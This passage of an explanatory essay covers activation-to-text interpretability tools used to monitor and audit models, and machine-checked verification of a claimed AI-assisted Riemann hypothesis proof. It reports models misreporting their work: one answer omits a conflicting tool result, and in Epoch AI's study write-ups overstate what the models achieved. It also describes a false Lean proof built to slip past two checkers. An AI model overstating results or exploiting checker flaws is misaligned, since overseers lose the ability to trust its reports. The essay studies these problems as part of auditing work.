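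Several tests suggest that the descriptions reflect the activity. Rewording them or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the wording was not acting as a secret code. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

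The translator has also helped to explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activity mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the user were a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum that came to 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. A feature for numbers ending in 91, found in a separate trace, supported this.

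Translators can also put into words some of a model's tacit knowledge, Polanyi's term for what someone knows but cannot tell. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It usually did better from the translator's descriptions of its own activity than from the essays. The same was true for the age of bloggers and the period in which a book was written. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so less of this knowledge was tacit in the stronger model.

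### Descriptions that are wrong or beside the point

The translators also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translator's description included a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore advise readers to rely on themes and repeated claims. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read. Auditors care mostly about the model's reasoning, and nobody has a record of that reasoning to check the claims against.

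More training does not necessarily make descriptions of a model's internal activity more accurate. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased, and slowed the increase by having the descriptions account for a range of possible activity instead of a single set of numbers. Bazzani and Mossing used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. A little of this training made the descriptions more accurate, but too much made them vague.

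Bazzani and Mossing also found that some abilities declined with longer training, even as the reconstruction kept improving. For example, descriptions became less likely to name a plausible method behind a mathematical answer. A translator has limited space and fills it with whatever helps reconstruct the numbers, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) refers to this difference between identifying the activity inside a model and explaining it.

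The same weakness appears when researchers ask what caused an answer. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether changes to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, as renaming the inputs did for Gemma. Claude could use any one of three tools for reading internal activity, including a translator of this kind. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone, and the same was true when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The translator's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the change did affect the behaviour.

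Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's internal activity may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. That would be unsurprising, because a network can respond to the name "max" without representing anywhere that it would have responded differently to "a". If so, better translators of the activity will not supply the missing information, and auditors will have to find causes by changing the prompt or the activity and observing the effect.

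The translator also needs a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a conversation. Simpler tools, such as the Jacobian lens, need less. The lens estimates how small changes in a middle layer would affect the output and uses this to list the concepts that the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by making separate estimates for different kinds of activity and mostly discarding the poor ones. The improved lens is still a single fixed calculation for each layer, so it is much less able than a language model to make things up, but it gives a list of words instead of an explanation.

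### How much of a model researchers can explain

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in an update published on 3 December 2026 that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this as a basis for monitoring its models. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

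Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where it could measure progress. Two leading teams have thus given up full explanation as their immediate goal. This is evidence about what is feasible and useful now, but it doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible.

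Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent were. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Even if he is right, they would still need to understand how very many neurons work together to produce an answer. But his result shows that how hard a network is to understand depends partly on its design.

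### What makes a system opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed an influential definition of a black box in a 2009 paper on computer simulation. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its results. He called it essentially opaque if the person could never know all this, given the kind of being they are.

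On this definition, opacity always depends on the observer. A model may be opaque to a customer and less so to a researcher who can trace its activity. Even essential opacity depends on the person's limits as well as the machine. No one can follow billions of weights in their head, so a large model may well be essentially opaque to any unaided person, though it may not be to people with better tools. Opacity also depends on which facts bear on accepting a result. For a sum of two small numbers, someone may need to know only the two paths that produce it, but for many answers nobody yet knows what the relevant facts are.

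People may have good reason to rely on a system even if its opacity cannot be removed. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing that the next prediction will be true or very nearly so, although we do not fully understand how AlphaFold works.

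In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a general view of this kind, which they call computational reliabilism. It builds on the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process, just as people trusted their eyesight long before anyone understood the eye. For computers, Durán and Formanek count a history of successful use as one sign of reliability, along with software tests and expert judgement.

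A short calculation shows how far a record can take us. If a system has an error rate e, its chance of answering n questions without a mistake is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

This falls to 5 per cent when e is about 3/n. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, we can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the next question is of the same kind as the first thousand. That assumption is reasonable for many proteins but much less so for a chatbot, whose users may ask about anything.

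An explanation can help show where a model's track record stops applying. For example, the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition gives a reason to expect trouble with very large numbers, which a perfect record on two-digit sums would not reveal. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. An explanation can increase that willingness without making the system more reliable.

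### People misreport their reasons too

Requiring a machine to explain itself accurately sets a stricter standard than we set for one another. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered evidence that people often do not know what influenced them. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked about it directly.

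They also recounted a much older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the tests of language models. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually brushed against a cord so that it swung. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third reported the hint, even when he pressed them. One of them, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

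Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often give reasons that seem plausible to them instead of remembering what happened. Haiku's account of carrying the one fits that description. Unfaithful explanations are therefore not unique to machines or to learning from text, and they do not by themselves prevent people from being useful experts. We rely on a doctor more because of her training, results and the colleagues who would notice her mistakes than because of her account of how she recognised an illness.

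The comparison with doctors has limits. Doctors have broadly similar minds, and we know from long experience what kinds of mistakes they make. A new language model may fail in ways that neither its users nor its developers have seen before, and the developer may replace it before anyone has much of a record of its failures. Its written reasoning is also easier to mistake for a transcript of its thinking than a doctor's later explanation is.

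In one respect, though, auditors can find out more about a model than about a person. They can run the same model on the same question repeatedly, with and without a hint, and so discover an influence that the model never mentions. Maier could not make people forget the swinging cord and try again without it. It is hard to know which influence to test, however, because nothing in a real question marks which part is the hint.

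## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checking an answer without following the reasoner

An auditor who can check a model's answer directly doesn't need a faithful account of its reasoning. Mathematics has the strictest checks of this kind, and in November 2026 mathematicians applied them to a claimed proof of their most famous open problem, the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he believed that he and Claude had found a proof. He had guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

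Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge released this one without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading the code at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. For large enough s it is the sum

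ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½, which gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, has been working on a separate attempt, a 940-page manuscript that he says is far from ready. A person's proof in ordinary mathematical prose can therefore be much harder to audit than a language model's proof in code.

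### What a proof checker does

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, use a very small example, that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. To prove that n² is odd too, one has to supply a whole number m such that n² = 2m + 1. The proof goes as follows:

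1. Suppose n = 2k + 1.
2. Let m = 2k² + 2k.
3. Then 2m + 1 = 4k² + 4k + 1 = (2k + 1)² = n².

The checker confirms that each step follows from the rules. If the proof had used m = 2k² + k, the third step would have given 4k² + 2k + 1, which is not n² in general, and the checker would have rejected the proof. The checker's result is the same whether m came from insight, a lucky guess or a language model that would give a false account of its method if asked.

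In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Much larger programs help people and models write them, but nobody has to trust those programs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. If a model makes up a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however confident the step sounds.

If a proof checker rejects a proof, only that proof has failed, and the statement may still be true. Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. That limit does not apply to a proof checker, which only has to examine the proof it is given.

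### What mathematicians still have to trust

In July 2026, a mistake in Lean's kernel let a false proof through. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan used the same gap to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

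Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails when you need it. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. When an OpenAI researcher then used an AI to search the kernel for more bugs, it found several, and nanoda caught all of them, which partly answers Paulson. But one cannot simply multiply the two small chances of failure, because someone searching for weaknesses can look for a pair that fit together. Kumar's proof was built so that the part the kernel ignored was one that the old nanoda accepted.

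Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and proved that everything it accepts holds in a standard model built from sets. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Con-leche could still go wrong if there were a bug in the software that turns its code into a running program. So Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, thinks it very unlikely that the same bug would affect both versions.

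The proof about con-leche also assumes that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so mathematicians have to either assume set theory's consistency or prove it from stronger assumptions. This limit applies to people as well as computers.

Lean lets an author add new axioms, so a dishonest author could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran that check on all five of Alpöge's main theorems, which cover the hypothesis and its extension to a family of related functions. They depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use. Rubinstein also compiled all 175,187 files, ran them through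 the kernel again and had nanoda check the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems rest, all without errors.

Finally, the formal statement has to mean what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

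In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. People would soon notice the error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof and it would seem to establish more than it did.

For the Riemann hypothesis the risk is small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on the formal statement in Mathlib more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have bent it to fit one. It is also short:

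if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = ½.

The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis therefore excludes s = 1.

Software can then confirm that a proof proves the right statement. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura gives the example of a challenge to supply a number and prove that it is greater than 37. A solver may answer 38 but may not change the 37. Two tools of this kind confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.

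But no program can check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, and for some theorems people have hardly begun checking. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups, and thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that the proof went through.

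### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. It has since withdrawn three, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Like the wrong value of m in the small example, a wrong sign is easy for a reader to miss, but the kernel cannot accept it.

Having Lean code does not mean a paper has been certified, though. According to Xena, 290 theorems had Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet done the checks that the Riemann proof went through a few weeks later, though Xena's author has no reason to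 expect failures.

The same gap appears in OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which it released in December. Lean has checked a proof that one space has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* that the Lean proof does not cover the accompanying papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

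Some mathematicians already wait for the check before they announce a result. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Tristan Buckmaster published three results on the equations of fluid flow in September but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it.

### Where checking the answer is enough

Engineers also use Lean to check software. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses it to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Its engineers write a model of the program in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then test whether the production code behaves the same way. Because the proofs cover only the model, customers also depend on those tests. They depend too on someone having thought of the right properties, since proving that strangers can't read a file doesn't show that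 the program won't crash.

Outside mathematics and software, where there is no kernel, an experiment or a source can still settle some claims without anyone following the reasoning behind them. A lawyer can look up a court decision that a chatbot cites, and a laboratory can measure the shape of a protein that a model has predicted. These checks are weaker than a formal proof because instruments have errors and databases have gaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which is close to what Collins calls a closed domain.

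Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique, a task at the edge of such a domain. In the study, Owen and Bye ask in their title whether AI can automate AI research yet, and answer "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The models fell far short of the human technique, but their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

Running an experiment again can confirm the figures in a write-up, but it can't settle whether the write-up interprets them correctly, for example when it says that the improvement is significant, that the comparison was fair or that the method works for the reason given. To judge those claims, a reader has to know which comparisons the model left out and what else could explain the result. Epoch could see the exaggeration easily because it had the human technique to compare with. A company that asks a model to solve a problem nobody has solved would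 have no such comparison.

In formal mathematics, the claim is the same sentence that the proof checker verifies. A model can describe its theorem as a breakthrough, but it cannot get the checker to accept a stronger theorem than the one it has proved. In experimental research, better training might make write-ups more honest, since developers could reward models for reporting figures that others can reproduce. Training would help less with interpretation, because developers would first have to agree on what counts as an honest reading of the results.

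### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, as well as show that it is. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, they used a computer to check the many cases, and their proof was controversial. William Thurston later wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected people's desire to understand why it was true. Such understanding is also useful, because an idea that explains one theorem often helps to prove others.

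In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), welcomes the proof as the possible beginning of a new mathematics, but keeps telling students that "understanding is the goal" and that mathematics is not a race to prove things by pressing buttons. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but warn against rushing to turn all of mathematics into code. They think doing this poorly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

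The usual reply is that people can shorten and explain a proof once they have it. The Riemann proof supports this. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking this version the next day, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Hales describes an earlier example, a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

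Sernau's group also produced an edition meant for reading, which is four times as long as the compact one. Rubinstein, with the help of several AI systems, has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two simpler estimates. The guide reduces the inequality to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove. So within days of the announcement, mathematicians had an outline of the argument but not a complete, readable account.

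AI systems helped write the guide, and they may describe the proof wrongly, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it added numbers. Haiku's users had nothing to compare its description with until researchers traced its activity. But anyone who doubts a step in the guide can look for it in the proof's code, which the kernel has already checked.

Poor exposition partly results from what developers ask for. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics online, passed on a complaint that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. A researcher had asked Claude to rewrite one and got a better version, which raised the question of why OpenAI had not done the same. theHigherGeometer also relayed a forecast that people will produce enlightening accounts of these proofs, but that it will take time.

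This may not work for every theorem, because some short statements have only extremely long proofs. If a program could calculate, from a statement's length, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could determine whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. Turing's result rules this out. People may therefore have to accept some theorems solely because a checker has verified their proofs, whether a person or a machine found them.

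Explaining the proof will also not show how Claude found it, so it will not help anyone judge how far to trust Claude's answers when a proof checker cannot verify them.
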